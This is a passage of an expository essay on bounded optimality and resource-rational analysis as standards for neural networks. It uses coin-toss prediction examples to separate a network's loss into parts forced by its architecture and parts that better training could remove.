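For a neural network, the architecture and hardware are the machine, and the parameters are the program. If the score is minus the log loss, the bounded-optimal network has the parameters that give the lowest expected loss the architecture allows. The network with the three-toss limit meets this standard if it answers 0.735 after any three heads and gives equally good answers after other tosses.

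### When computation has a price

Bounded optimality treats the machine's limits as fixed. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt the idea to human thinking and also charge for the time and mental effort that a decision uses. Among the methods that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected value of the result − expected cost of the computation.

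Computation takes time and effort that could have been used elsewhere, so we add the value of that other use to the model's loss. For example, a language model might have a loss of 0.30 bits when it answers at once and 0.05 bits when it first writes out its reasoning. If the user values the extra computation at 0.10 bits, writing out the reasoning is better, because the total is only 0.15 bits. If the user values it at 0.40 bits, the total rises to 0.45 bits and the model should answer at once.

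Taking into account the resources that thinking uses, such as time, can reverse a judgement. Lieder and Griffiths report that research on decisions had often concluded that people think too little and decide too quickly. Other researchers then compared people with the best trade-off between speed and accuracy on simple visual tasks, such as judging which way most of the dots in a group were moving. By that standard, people gathered too much information before deciding.

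Lieder and Griffiths use resource rationality mainly to generate hypotheses about how the mind works. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Why the attainable standards are still hard to apply

A bounded-optimal program always exists if only finitely many programs fit on the machine, but finding it may be impossible in practice. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs. In *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, Das (2006) supports bounded optimality as a goal but objects that it moves the burden of rationality from the agent to its designer, whose problem is also intractable. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) similarly describe resource rationality as an attempt to make thinking feasible by shifting part of the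 burden elsewhere.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people do not have to solve the optimisation problem for every decision. Evolution, learning and childhood development have already done much of the optimisation, and a person can rely on the simple methods they produced. These processes have limits too, so Lieder and Griffiths do not expect the methods to be perfect. Training plays a similar part for a neural network, and its developers can spread the computation it requires over billions of later uses.

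Saying that a network only behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule also doesn't seem to avoid the problem that the rule is hard to apply. Wright and van Rooij, in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, examine five readings of "as if" in theories of human thought and conclude that none of them avoids this problem. Their reasoning seems to apply to networks too. Even approximate inference can be intractable, and a network that gives good answers to a hard problem has to compute them somehow.

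Das suggests settling for the best known program, tested on problems as realistic as possible. Russell and Subramanian relax the standard differently. A program meets their weaker requirement if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. For unknown deadlines, they construct a program that runs a sequence of procedures designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If each procedure is the best for its own deadline, the combined program meets the requirement on a machine four times as fast.

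Das's other objection concerns the probabilities p(E). Someone has to decide which problems the agent should expect, and for a network this amounts to choosing a prior over tasks. In the example with a three-toss limit, the best answer after three heads is 0.735 if a tenth of coins always land heads, but 0.944 if half of them do. Limiting the computation doesn't help us choose between these proportions.

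Lieder and Griffiths use the environments to which the mind has adapted. They suggest, for instance, that human memory may be better suited to navigation and social life than to remembering ten-digit numbers. When a person has only limited information about the environment, Lieder and Griffiths average over the possible environments, which again requires weighting them. Das would use the problems an agent would face once deployed in the real world. This works better for a mail sorter than for a language model, whose users may ask almost anything.

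Russell and Subramanian's weaker standard has a version that needs no probabilities, in which a program's rating is its lowest score among environments of equal complexity. But this version still requires a choice of environments and of a complexity measure, and a program that does well in the worst case may do poorly in ordinary cases. Bounded optimality and resource rationality therefore remove the requirement of unlimited computation without settling which prior is right.

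### Dividing a measured shortfall

Lieder and Griffiths note that poor performance can result from a poor strategy, limited resources or a combination of the two. For a network, bounded optimality provides a way to separate these causes. If the "best network" is the one with the lowest expected loss that the same architecture allows, then

η = (best network's loss − mixture's loss) + (trained network's loss − best network's loss).

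Because the machine is limited, every network of a given kind falls short of the mixture by at least as much as the best one does. This minimum shortfall is Li and Teng's representation error. Better parameters could remove the rest of a network's shortfall.

Both parts can be calculated for a network whose input is only the last three tosses. Over sequences of ten tosses, the best such network loses 0.248 bits more than the mixture, because its input doesn't show whether a tail came before the last three heads. Suppose training produces a network that outputs 0.60 after three heads instead of 0.735 and is otherwise as good as possible. It loses another 0.086 bits, so η is 0.334 bits, about three quarters of which the three-toss limit makes unavoidable.

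How much of the shortfall is avoidable depends on which limits count as fixed, as Carr's account of "ought" would suggest. If the network has access to the number of tosses so far, it could match the mixture exactly with one more bit of memory to record whether a tail has appeared. A developer who can add that bit should count the whole shortfall as avoidable.

For larger networks, nobody can search every parameter setting, but comparisons can set limits on each part.

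| Comparison | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same architecture for longer, on more data or by another method | Loss falls | Better training can remove at least this much |
| Work out parameters for the same architecture by hand | They beat the trained network | The architecture allows a better answer that training did not find |
| Train a larger network equally thoroughly | It does better, and further training no longer helps the smaller one | The smaller network's limits probably force the difference |
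| Prove a minimum loss for any predictor with the same limits | The minimum is above the mixture's loss | The limits force at least this much |

Training the same architecture differently can show how much of its error is avoidable. The transformer that Agarwal and colleagues tuned for hidden Markov models had almost none of the error of an untuned one of similar size, so nearly all of that error was avoidable. Feder and Urbanke's finding that four layers did better than two is harder to interpret, because the two-layer network may have reached its limit or the deeper network may have been easier to train. Training the two-layer network for much longer would help to decide between these explanations.

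Even if better parameters exist, every feasible training method may fail to find them. Suppose a network has to predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator that always uses the same secret seed. Parameters that contain the seed would predict the output almost perfectly, and a modest network could hold them. But training would have to recover the seed from the output, which no feasible method can do. The resulting loss comes from the limits on training rather than the limits on the machine that runs the network.

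Developers should also make these comparisons separately for rare tasks, since networks with equal average error can differ greatly on them. But a poor result on one task is not enough to show that the training was poor, because a network of fixed size might have to give up some accuracy on rare tasks to do well on common ones. Das points out that an agent with many jobs and limited resources may do best overall without being the best possible at any single job.

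Even for a large language model, whose η is unknown, developers can measure an avoidable part of the gap by training a better network with the same architecture and comparing the two networks' losses on the same data, because the mixture's loss cancels out. To find out how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable for any network of that size, they would need a proof, or a smaller problem whose exact answer they can calculate.
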